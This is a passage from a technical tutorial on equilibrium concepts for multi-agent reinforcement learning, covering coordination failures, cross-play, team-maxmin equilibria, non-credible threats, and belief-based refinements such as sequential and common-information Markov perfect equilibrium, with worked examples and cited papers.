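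For $p$ between −6 and 0, following the signal is the best reply to every plan of the partner, so FF is the only equilibrium. The gain from leaving LL is $3 + 0.5p$, which reaches zero at $p = -6$, and for every lower $p$ LL and RR are equilibria too. FF remains an equilibrium for every negative $p$, because a single rescuer who stops following its signal makes splitting up more likely. This holds even below $p = -18.75$, where FF has a lower return than LL.

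| Reward for splitting up | FF | LL and RR | One follows, one goes left | II | Equilibria in deterministic plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.36 | 0 | 2 | −6.64 | FF |
| −10 | 2.8 | 0 | −2 | −9.2 | FF, LL, RR |
| −20 | −0.4 | 0 | −7 | −12.4 | FF, LL, RR, II |

When the reward for splitting up is below about −16.7, even II, in which both rescuers go where the victim probably isn't, is an equilibrium. With a reward of −20, for example, II has a return of −12.4, and if either rescuer alone corrected its mistake, the return would fall to −13.6.

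Training can end at the worse equilibria. Suppose both rescuers run the same policy, which goes left after a left signal and goes right with probability $x$ after a right signal. With $p = -10$ the return is $6.8x^2 - 4x$, which falls until $x = 5/17 \approx 0.29$ and then rises. Gradient ascent therefore goes to LL if $x$ starts below 0.29 and to FF if it starts above.

Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) trained two agents on a game with the same difficulty in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*. The first agent can take a safe reward of 5, or enter a state where both agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe reward is an equilibrium whenever the second agent would choose each action with probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The agents usually moved towards this equilibrium at first, yet all ten runs ended with a reward near 10. The policies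 always gave every action a nonzero probability, so the first agent still entered the risky state occasionally, which gave the second agent a reason to settle on one action.

Peshkin and colleagues also proved that if agents with separate parameters all follow the gradient of the shared return, they make the same updates as one learner that adjusts all the parameters together. Learners with a shared reward are therefore all maximizing the same function, so the cycles seen in matching pennies can't arise if the steps are small and the gradients exact. The learners can still stop at a local optimum that isn't an equilibrium.

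### Teams that share one policy

The simple proof fails when all agents share one policy, but a different argument often works. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) considers games with a common payoff in which some players are interchangeable, so that swapping their strategies leaves the payoff unchanged. It proves that a profile is a Nash equilibrium if interchangeable players use the same strategy and no small change that keeps their strategies equal raises the payoff. Unlike Peshkin's local optima, these profiles are stable against large deviations as well as small ones.

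To see why, suppose that one of $k$ interchangeable players could gain $g > 0$ by switching to some plan. Let all $k$ players shift a small share δ of their probability to that plan. The probability that exactly one of them actually switches is about $k\delta$, and the probability that two or more do is of order $\delta^2$. The payoff changes by

$$k\delta g + O(\delta^2),$$

which is positive for small δ. The original profile was therefore not a local optimum among shared strategies.

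The theorem assumes a common payoff. When rewards conflict, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best shared policy can be for everyone to cooperate, which is not an equilibrium. If payoffs differ by at most ε, Emmons and colleagues still get an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a multiple of ε by deviating, where the multiple depends on the game. The agents don't have to be physically alike, as long as each has the same chance of ending up in each role and the shared policy is fixed before anybody knows the roles.

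A more serious restriction for neural networks is that the proof shifts probability onto a whole plan, so it concerns mixed strategies, whereas a network changes its action probabilities one decision at a time. The player in the earlier example can take 1 now, or go right and later choose between 0 and 2. Suppose its plan is to take 1 now, and to take 0 if it ever goes right. As a mixed strategy, this plan is not a local optimum, because moving 1% of the probability to "go right, then take 2" gains 0.01. As a policy, the same plan is a local optimum, as the gradient calculation for this player showed. A network can therefore settle at a local optimum to which the theorem does not apply. Emmons and colleagues note this gap between mixed and behaviour strategies, and add that their proof doesn't cover Gaussian policies, which can't move probability onto a single action.

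The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good return, since LL is a local optimum among shared policies when splitting up carries a penalty of 10. In another example, two taxis each choose between a group of passengers going home and a group going to work. Together they earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. Under the best shared policy, each taxi tosses a fair coin, and they earn 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, so retraining one against a frozen copy of the other doesn't raise the return, even though they could earn 2 by coordinating.

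The taxis' equilibrium is also fragile. If one taxi becomes slightly more likely to choose home, the other strictly prefers work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, a local optimum among shared strategies remains a local optimum when players can change their strategies separately if and only if it is deterministic. In random symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared strategy they found was randomised, and so unstable in this sense, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

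### Potential games

Learners with different rewards can still increase a common function. This happens in a *potential game*, which has a function Φ such that, whenever a single player changes its strategy, the change in that player's return equals the change in Φ. With a shared reward, Φ is the return. The proof that an optimal joint policy is an equilibrium also applies to Φ, so any maximum of Φ is an equilibrium.

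A high potential does not guarantee high returns. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section is a potential game, with Φ equal to 0 at (C, C), 1 when exactly one player defects and 3 at (D, D), so maximising Φ leads to mutual defection.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* proves that agents can learn an equilibrium of a certain kind of partially observable potential game without communicating. Each agent sees only its own observations, actions and rewards. It estimates the value of each action from a window of recent history and shifts its policy part of the way towards the best one, which avoids the cycles that full simultaneous updates can cause. The proof makes these assumptions:

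- Each agent has its own hidden state, which only its own actions influence, and its own observations of it. Agents affect each other only through the rewards.
- The rewards at every step have a potential.
- Beliefs forget their starting point. When two different histories continue with the same action and observation, the difference between the resulting beliefs shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\rho$.
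- Every observation has probability at least β in every state.
- The policies met during training visit the histories that a best response would visit often enough. A constant κ, at least 1, measures how far they fall short.

With high probability, at least one of the joint policies produced during training is then an ε-Nash equilibrium, even against deviating agents that remember the full history. The theorem doesn't identify which one, so the researcher still has to test them. The number of updates needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, while the window grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\rho$. The total number of episodes is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning a power of the problem's parameters whose exponent grows logarithmically. Unlike in earlier methods that rely on agents sharing information, this total doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents.

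The guarantee still requires far more training than is practical. For two agents with two actions and two observations each, 50 steps, $\rho = 0.5$, $\beta = \varepsilon = 0.1$ and the best case $\kappa = 1$, the theorem requires a window of at least 22 steps and more than $10^{100}$ episodes per update. The algorithm converged in the paper's simulations of two small environments, so the worst-case bound is probably very loose.

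Separate hidden states are a strong assumption too, because it excludes the rescuers, whose signals both depend on where the victim is, and any task in which one agent's action changes what another observes. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Pairing agents from different training runs

In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, it doesn't matter which equilibrium each player has learned. Let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ be equilibria, and let $U$ be player 1's return. Player 2 can't lower player 1's return by leaving $y$, and player 1 can't raise it by leaving $x'$, so

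$$U(x, y) \le U(x, y') \le U(x', y').$$

Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequalities, so all these returns are equal. Neither player can then gain by deviating from $(x, y')$, because $x$ guarantees player 1 at least this value and $y'$ prevents player 1 from getting more. If the two original profiles are only ε-Nash equilibria, $(x, y')$ is at worst a 4ε-Nash equilibrium.

With a shared reward, this fails. If one training run of the rescuers ends at LL and another at RR, two rescuers, one from each run, will always split up. When splitting up carries a penalty of 20, LL and RR are both optimal, so longer training doesn't avoid the problem. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to treating the team as one planner, which preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal joint action each agent will select.

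*Cross-play* measures this. If $J$ is the shared return and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are joint policies of two agents from separate runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define

$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1, \rho_2) + J(\rho_1, \pi_2)\right]$$

and compare the average over pairs of runs with the self-play score $J(\pi)$. A large gap doesn't count against either run's equilibrium claim. It shows that the runs have settled on incompatible equilibria. A cross-play score *above* the self-play score would be evidence against an equilibrium, because putting one outside agent into a team is a unilateral deviation.

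*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players earn a reward if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play learn to pull one of the nine and earn 1, but two separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do better at the equilibrium where both pull the tenth lever and earn 0.9, but ordinary training for the highest return does not favor it.

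Their algorithm, Other-Play, trains each agent with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled. If $\phi$ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged, the objective is

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right].$$

For the rescuers, the only such relabelling that changes anything swaps left and right. It turns "always left" into "always right" and leaves "follow the signal" unchanged. When the reward for splitting up is −20, LL therefore scores $(0 - 20)/2 = -10$ under Other-Play and FF scores −0.4. Other-Play selects FF, which is not optimal, but a separately trained partner will also choose it.

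Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The relabellings permute the card colours. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, starting from an existing algorithm called SAD.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
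| SAD with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

No team can score more than 25, so a joint policy that scores 23.97 is a 1.03-Nash equilibrium. Yet agents from different near-equilibria of this quality scored 2.52 together. Other-Play also helped with human partners. In a small test, twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent.

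Hu and colleagues argued that if everyone uses Other-Play, nobody gains by choosing a different training method, and that no other such equilibrium among training methods has a higher payoff. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that the proof assumes the Other-Play objective has a single maximiser. If it has several incompatible maximisers, two training runs can still converge to different ones, which may explain the gap of more than 8 points that remains between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play. They repaired the theorem by adding a rule that breaks ties the same way in every run. As they point out, though, this line of research was trying to avoid arbitrary rules agreed in advance.

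A later paper, *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), learns relabellings that preserve a policy's expected return, a larger set than those that leave the whole game unchanged, and gets better cross-play with them. According to Wolski and colleagues, *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) shows that the size of the training algorithm's bonus for random behaviour can substantially affect cross-play.

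Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents trained from different seeds of one program are a fair substitute for agents written by independent teams. They trained 176 Other-Play policies with 22 variants of the code on Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the 11 variants that played well with themselves. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, which supports the usual practice of testing with different seeds, at least for one algorithm on one game. When several options remain symmetric within an episode, removing arbitrary conventions doesn't determine which option the agents should choose. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this case by giving the agents a signal based on what both are attending to.

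### When the team is the player

These equilibrium claims all treat each agent as a player. If one company or program controls several agents, it can change all their policies together, so the relevant deviation is a joint one by the team. At LL with a splitting cost of 10, no rescuer can gain by deviating alone, but the team can gain 2.8 by deviating together. When the team is treated as a single player and has no opponents, an equilibrium is an optimal joint policy.

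For teams that face an opponent, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* replaces each team with a single coordinator who acts at every member's information sets. If the members can't communicate, the coordinator has imperfect recall. Independent policies for the members correspond to a behaviour strategy of the coordinator, and a plan for the whole team drawn at random before play corresponds to a mixed strategy.

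This gives two solution concepts for a team with members $1, \ldots, k$ and return $U$ against an adversary with policy $y$. A *team-maxmin equilibrium*, which Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced in 1997, has the members randomise independently and guarantees the team

$$v_{\text{ind}} = \max_{\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k} \min_y U(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k, y).$$

A *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation* lets them draw a joint plan from any distribution μ, using a shared seed that the adversary can't see:

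$$v_{\text{cor}} = \max_{\mu} \min_y U(\mu, y).$$

Suppose two teammates replace the forgetful shooter in the penalty shoot-out. Each picks a side without seeing the other's pick, and they earn 1 if the picks agree and the keeper dives the other way. This three-player game has several equilibria, whereas the game between the keeper and one forgetful shooter who randomises separately at each pick had none.

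| Who coordinates | What they play | Team's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both pick left and the keeper dives left | 0 |
| The members agree on independent policies | Everybody tosses a fair coin | 1/4 |
| The members also share a secret coin | Both pick the side that the coin shows, and the keeper tosses a fair coin | 1/2 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium because neither teammate can score by changing sides alone. The second row is the team-maxmin equilibrium, which is also a Nash equilibrium among the three players. Von Stengel and Koller proved that against a single adversary, the team-maxmin equilibrium is always the best Nash equilibrium for the team. The third row is an equilibrium only if the team counts as one player with a mixed strategy. If the keeper could read the seed, the payoff would drop to 0.

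*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) shows that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium, even with two teammates and two actions each. It also shows that sharing a secret seed multiplies the team's guaranteed payoff by at most $m^{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of players, including the adversary, and $m$ is the number of actions each player has. The shoot-out reaches this limit, which is $2^{3-2} = 2$ in that game.

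Teammates can also use a shared seed to hide information from an opponent. In an example from *Efficient representations*, one teammate sees a random bit and sends a public one-bit message. The other teammate and an opponent then guess the bit, and the team wins 1 if only the teammate is right and loses 1 otherwise. With independent policies, the team can guarantee only −1/2, because any message that informs the teammate also informs the opponent. If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the message will give the bit or its opposite, the teammate always guesses correctly, the opponent can only guess at random, and the team's value rises to 0.

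The team-maxmin value is unique, so it also removes some of the ambiguity about which equilibrium to aim for, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out. But Basilico and colleagues report that even approximating the value to within $3/m^2$ is intractable with three players, $m$ actions each and payoffs of 0 or 1. For a fixed error, a quasi-polynomial algorithm exists. The correlated version is a linear program in the payoff table, but for games with several steps the problem is NP-hard in the size of the game tree.

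If teammates can exchange messages during play, the researcher needs another equilibrium concept. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes a correlation device, which gives all its recommendations before play, from a communication device, which gives them during the game. To test whether a team can gain by deviating, the researcher freezes the opponents and retrains all the team's members together, with whatever seed or messages they will have during play.

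## Hidden states and histories that are never reached

At a history that play never reaches, the Nash condition allows any behaviour, however bad, as long as no other agent gains by steering play there. Stricter concepts, known as refinements, also restrict behaviour at these histories. Private information makes refinements harder to state and to test.

### The entry game

A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, controls. If it enters, the incumbent either accepts it or fights a price war. The entrant's payoff comes first:

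| | Accept | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

The game has two equilibria in deterministic plans. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accepts. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. Planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff in this equilibrium, since it never has to carry out the plan. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accepting. Game theorists call such a plan a *non-credible threat*.

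Self-play can end at the equilibrium with the threat. Let the entrant enter with probability $e$ and the incumbent fight with probability $f$. The gradients of their returns are

$$\frac{\partial U_E}{\partial e} = 1 - 2f, \qquad \frac{\partial U_I}{\partial f} = -2e.$$

The incumbent learns to accept at a rate proportional to the probability of entry. If both players follow these gradients in small steps of equal size, $e^2 - (f - 1/2)^2$ stays constant until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. From $e = 0.2$ and $f = 0.9$, the entrant stops entering when $f$ has fallen only to about 0.85, and learning ends. From $e = 0.2$ and $f = 0.6$, the incumbent's $f$ falls below 1/2 before the entrant stops entering, and the run ends with entry. The learning curves are flat at the end of both runs.

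In the first run, the incumbent's behaviour after entry is left over from early training. If the incumbent is a neural network, this behaviour may also drift, because updates for other situations change the same weights.

Exploration removes the threat, at least in principle. If the entrant always enters at least 1% of the time, $f$ keeps falling, and once it is below 1/2 the entrant learns to enter. Reinhard Selten's *perfect equilibrium* (1975) makes this idea precise. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) restates it using perturbed games, in which every action must have some minimum probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of these games as the minimum goes to zero. In the entry game, any forced entry makes planning to fight worse for the incumbent than planning to accept, so the only perfect equilibrium is entry followed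 by acceptance. Approximate training can still miss it, because with 1% forced entry a plan to fight lowers the incumbent's expected return by only 0.02.

### Subgame perfection

A *proper subgame* is a part of the game tree that starts at a single position, contains everything that can follow it, and does not split any information set. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every proper subgame, whether or not play reaches it. In the entry game, the incumbent's only equilibrium choice in the proper subgame after entry is to accept, so subgame perfection rules out the threat.

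Garrido-Merchán equates subgame perfection with Bellman's principle of optimality from reinforcement learning. Subgame perfection corresponds to methods such as value iteration, which pick the best action in every state, including those the final policy never visits. A policy gradient increases only the return from the initial states, so it corresponds to the weaker Nash condition.

In two-player zero-sum games, bad play off the path does less harm. Schmid notes that an optimal policy can guarantee the value of the game and still play badly in some subgames. If the opponent reaches one of these by mistake, the policy may lose the advantage it gained from that mistake, but its return never falls below the guaranteed value. In the entry game, which is not zero-sum, the threat determines whether the incumbent gets 2 or 1.

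What a policy does in states that play doesn't reach can still prevent zero-sum training from converging. Schmid describes self-play in which each player repeatedly switches to a best response to the other's latest policy. Suppose player 1 moves left or right, and player 2 sees the move and pays player 1 either 0 or 1. When player 1 goes left, player 2 can best respond by paying 0 after left and 1 after right, because play doesn't reach the right branch. Player 1 then switches to right, player 2 learns to pay 0 there but starts paying 1 after left, and the cycle repeats. The cycle disappears if player 2 always picks a best response that is also optimal in the subgames. Schmid adds that this remedy works only when players have no private information.

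### Private information and beliefs

Proper subgames are rare when agents have private information. A proper subgame can start only where every player can tell the current position from any position outside the subgame. In Kuhn poker, each player never knows which of two cards the opponent holds, so the only proper subgame is the whole game, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. The same is true of the rescuers' game, because their signals stay private to the end.

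The entry game has this problem if we change it slightly so that the entrant can enter with a strong or a weak product, and the incumbent sees that it has entered but not with which product.

| | Accept | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter with the strong product | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Enter with the weak product | 1, 1 | −2, x |

Suppose first that x is −1, so fighting is a mistake against either product. The incumbent's information set after entry contains two positions, and neither starts a proper subgame. Staying out under the threat of a fight is therefore subgame perfect.

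To exclude it, we have to say what the incumbent believes. An *assessment* consists of a strategy profile and a system of beliefs, which gives the probability of each position within every information set. It is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- At every information set, the player's strategy from there on maximises its expected return, given its beliefs and the others' strategies. This is *sequential rationality*.
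- The beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

With x = −1, accepting is better than fighting whatever the incumbent believes, so no perfect Bayesian equilibrium contains the threat.

Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs at an information set that has probability zero, and versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium differ in how much they require there. According to *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole defined their version only for a restricted class of games, and definitions without general rules for unreached information sets are a poor basis for game-solving algorithms. The paper adopts a later definition by Giacomo Bonanno, with rules based on the theory of how a rational agent revises beliefs after a surprise.

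David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *sequential equilibrium* (1982) is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires sequential rationality and *consistent* beliefs, which are the limits of beliefs produced by small trembles, as in the one-shot deviation principle. Because the same trembles must produce everyone's beliefs, two incumbents who watch the same entry must agree on how likely the product is to be strong, whereas the weakest versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allow one to be sure that it is strong and the other that it is weak. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) notes that Kreps and Wilson designed the concept partly because it is difficult to verify whether a Nash equilibrium is perfect.

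Even sequential equilibrium allows odd beliefs. Let x be 2, so that fighting pays off against the weak product. The incumbent prefers to fight if it thinks the product is weak with probability above 2/3. If the entrant trembles towards the weak product much more often than towards the strong one, an incumbent that sees entry will be almost certain that the product is weak. Staying out under the threat of a fight is then a sequential equilibrium. But the weak product is worse for the entrant than the strong one whatever the incumbent does, so the threat depends on the incumbent believing that the entrant has made a strictly dominated choice. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) finds the same flaw in a sequential equilibrium of a game about learning from experiments, and notes that leading refinements of sequential equilibrium exclude such beliefs.

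### Agents that forget

Sequential rationality asks what a player would prefer at each information set, and a forgetful player may prefer something that it cannot carry out. Halpern and Pass use an example by Piccione and Rubinstein. Chance draws left or right with equal probability. The agent sees the draw and can stop for a payoff of 2 or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the draw and picks a side:

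| | Pick left | Pick right |
|---|---|---|
| The draw was left | 3 | −6 |
| The draw was right | −2 | 4 |

The best policy is to stop after a left draw, and to go on and pick right after a right draw, which earns (2 + 4)/2 = 3 on average. After a left draw, however, the agent would rather go on and pick left, which earns 3 instead of 2. The agent cannot tell the draws apart when it picks, so it cannot pick left after a left draw and right after a right draw. No policy is therefore optimal after each of the two draws, and under the usual definition the game has no sequential equilibrium.

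Halpern and Pass allow a deviation that begins at an information set to change behaviour only there and at information sets that lie entirely after it. The information set where the agent picks a side can follow either draw, so a deviation that begins after a left draw cannot change that choice, and the best policy passes the test.

This rule alone is too weak. The policy that continues after a left draw, stops after a right draw and picks left earns only 2.5, yet no permitted deviation after either draw alone improves on it. Halpern and Pass therefore also test deviations that begin at several information sets together. With this addition, every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and their definition matches the usual one under perfect recall. They prove that an equilibrium exists in every finite game if absentminded players may mix over randomised policies.

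They call this an *ex ante* concept, because each player commits to a policy before play. A feedforward network with frozen weights fits that description. An agent that re-plans during an episode is closer to their *interim* concept, in which players may reconsider and remember that they did so. The absentminded driver's best *ex ante* policy is to leave at each exit with probability 1/3. On reaching an exit, the driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first, and would now prefer to leave with probability 2/3. Neither this game nor the game with the left or right draw has an interim equilibrium.

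### Markov perfect equilibrium needs a visible state

In a stochastic game where every agent sees the state, a *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a joint policy that depends only on the current state (and on the time step, if the horizon is finite) and is a Nash equilibrium from every state. Over a finite horizon, backward induction finds one. It solves a one-shot game for every state at the last step, then works back one step at a time, adding the equilibrium payoffs of the later games to the rewards.

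If the other agents' policies depend only on the current state, a deviating agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which remembering the past does not help. The deviation test therefore needs to consider only policies that depend on the current state. Restricting all agents to such policies does exclude some equilibria. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a single state, so its only Markov perfect equilibrium is permanent defection. Tit-for-tat does not qualify because it reacts to the last move.

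This definition does not work when no agent sees the state. For the rescuers, the state is the victim's door, left or right. In the best equilibrium from each state, both rescuers go to that door, but neither can follow a rule that depends on a state they don't see. Each agent's private belief about the state cannot replace it either, because the agent's best action also depends on what the others have observed.

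Hidden positions also lack fixed values, because the value of a move depends on how likely the player is to make it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes are 2 points instead of 1 whenever somebody plays scissors. Player 1 moves first, but player 2 does not see the move. In equilibrium, both play rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2, and each of player 1's moves is worth 0. A program that looks one move ahead therefore finds three moves worth 0 and has no basis for choosing the right probabilities. If player 1 played rock more often, player 2 would respond with more paper and rock would be worth less.

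### A game between virtual players

Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, recover a usable state from the information that the agents share:

1. Divide what agent $i$ knows at step $t$ into common information $c_t$, which every agent has, and private information $p_{i,t}$.
2. Replace agent $i$ with a *virtual player* that sees only $c_t$.
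3. Let this virtual player choose a *prescription* $\gamma_i$, a function that gives an action for every value that the agent's private information might have.
4. Apply the prescription to the actual private information, so that $a_{i,t} = \gamma_i(p_{i,t})$.
5. Update the common and private information, and repeat.

A policy is a table with one entry for each pair of common and private information. A virtual player's strategy is the same table with its entries grouped by the common information $c_t$. Corresponding profiles therefore have the same returns, and every deviation in one game has a counterpart in the other with the same gain. So a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the original game if and only if the matching profile is a Nash equilibrium among the virtual players, and ε-Nash equilibria carry over with the same ε. If the agents share no information, the virtual players choose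 whole plans without observing anything, like the four rules that label the rescuers' payoff table.

This new game needs a state. Let $\beta_t(s, p) = \Pr(s, p \mid c_t)$ be the probability of each environment state and each combination of private information, given what everybody knows. If $\beta_t$ does not depend on the players' past strategies, all virtual players can compute it, and it can serve as the state of a Markov game. Every value of $\beta_t$ starts its own game, so we can require equilibrium play even from values that are never reached, which proper subgames do not allow under private information.

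Backward induction now solves one small game for each belief, in which the agents see their private information and act once, and their payoffs include the value of the next belief. A Markov perfect equilibrium among the virtual players translates into what Nayyar and colleagues call a *common information based Markov perfect equilibrium* of the original game. They prove that every finite game that meets their conditions has such an equilibrium if the agents may randomise.

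In their example, two controllers each have two actions, and the state is 0 or 1. The first controller sees the state, and the second sees it correctly with probability 2/3. One step later, both learn everything about the previous step. The common information at step 2 therefore has 16 possible values, but these lead to only three different beliefs, because the next state depends only on whether the two actions matched and, if they did, on the previous state. A search through complete plans for a two-step game would cover $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) plans for each controller. Backward induction solves four small games, one at the first step and one for each belief at the second, with four prescriptions per controller in each.

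The difficulty reappears in the number of prescriptions. With $|A|$ actions and $|P|$ possible values of private information, a virtual player has $|A|^{|P|}$ deterministic prescriptions. If the private information is one of 52 cards and there are three actions, that is $3^{52}$, or about $6 \times 10^{24}$. If a player has two possible observations and two actions at each step, and privately remembers all of them, the virtual player already has $2^{32}$ prescriptions at the third step. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the equivalence to games that never end. The set of possible beliefs is then uncountable, so the paper's method truncates the histories.

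The method does not find every equilibrium. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) proves that exactly one equilibrium of this type exists under certain conditions on quadratic costs. It also shows by example that other Nash equilibria can exist.

### When beliefs depend on strategies

The assumption that the belief does not depend on strategies is strong. It holds if the agents share all observations and actions after one step, or if their actions do not influence the state and never reveal private information. It fails in poker, because what a bet reveals about a player's cards depends on how the player bets with each hand.

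The two games are still equivalent without the assumption, but the belief no longer works as a state. Suppose virtual player 1 computes $\beta_t$ as if player 2 follows the equilibrium. If player 2 deviates, player 1 cannot see the new prescriptions and keeps updating the wrong belief. Player 2 knows both the true belief and the wrong one, and its best response may use both. A deviation test limited to strategies that use only $\beta_t$ would then miss profitable deviations.

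Teams with a shared reward avoid this problem. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) replaces the team with a single coordinator that knows the common information and chooses everyone's prescriptions. The coordinator knows its own past prescriptions, so it can always compute the belief, and the team's problem becomes a single-agent one.

### Public belief states

In two-player zero-sum games, the corresponding object is the *public belief state*. Brown and colleagues explain it with a card game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, a referee holds the cards and the players can't see them. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the real card. Everyone can then update the probability of every card by Bayes' rule.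 This version has no private information. Its state consists of the public history and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card.

This game is equivalent to the original if both players' policies are common knowledge. Every public belief state then has a single value, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL learns these values by self-play and uses them to search ahead. During training, one player at a time makes random moves with a small probability, so that the value network is also trained on positions off the path. Letting both players explore at once would be correct but wasteful, since positions reached only if both deviate don't matter for a Nash equilibrium.

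The assumption that policies are known is a problem when ReBeL faces a real opponent. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, player 2 might estimate that player 1 plays rock with probability 0.4001, paper with 0.3999 and scissors with 0.2. Always playing paper is a best response to this estimate, but player 1 could then win 2 points every time by always playing scissors. ReBeL avoids this by stopping its search at a random iteration and assuming that both players use that iteration's policies. Its play then approximates a Nash equilibrium on average over these random draws. ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands. The guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. The network's input also grows with the number of private histories that fit the public record, which rules out games with little public information.

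Off-path behaviour can matter in zero-sum games too, for example when a program re-solves part of a game during play. Such programs start from a rough policy for the whole game, the blueprint. To keep the new solution safe, many use a *gadget game*, in which the opponent may refuse to enter the part being solved and instead collect what it would earn there against the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example based on matching pennies. Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 then either calls a side, winning 1 if it matches and 0 if not, or forfeits and loses 1.

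| Player 1's policy | Return against heads | Return against tails |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: forfeit or call heads, with equal probability | 0 | −0.5 |
| Equilibrium of the full game: call either side with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The blueprint is itself an equilibrium of the gadget game. Refusing is a best response for the opponent, so play never reaches player 1's decision, and forfeiting there doesn't lower player 1's payoff. In the full game the opponent cannot refuse, and player 1 can end up with −0.5 instead of 0.5. Kubíček and colleagues require the opponent to take each of its gadget actions with some small probability, which makes player 1 play sensibly after each of them. In benchmark games this reduced what a best-responding opponent could gain, in some cases by more than 50%.

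### What a trained policy has to show

| Claim | What the researcher has to test | Result for "stay out, fight if entered" |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | the best response of each agent from the start of the episode | passes, gain 0 |
| Subgame perfect | the same from the start of every proper subgame | fails, gain 2 after entry |
| Perfect Bayesian | the best response from every information set, with stated beliefs that obey Bayes' rule | fails |
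| Sequential | the same, with beliefs that come from one sequence of shrinking trembles | fails |
| Markov perfect | policies that use only a state everybody sees, and best responses from every such state | fails |

Even the Nash test depends on behaviour off the path. To test the entrant, the researcher makes it enter, and the result depends on what the incumbent's network does in a situation it may never have trained on. A second training run with identical learning curves might produce an incumbent that accepts entry, and staying out would then not be an equilibrium. The researcher therefore has to run the test on the exact weights the claim is about.

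For the stronger claims, the researcher needs an environment that can start from a chosen history. When agents have private information, the researcher draws the starting history at random, according to the agent's beliefs, from the hidden histories that fit what the agent has seen. A policy network outputs only actions, so the researcher has to supply the beliefs.

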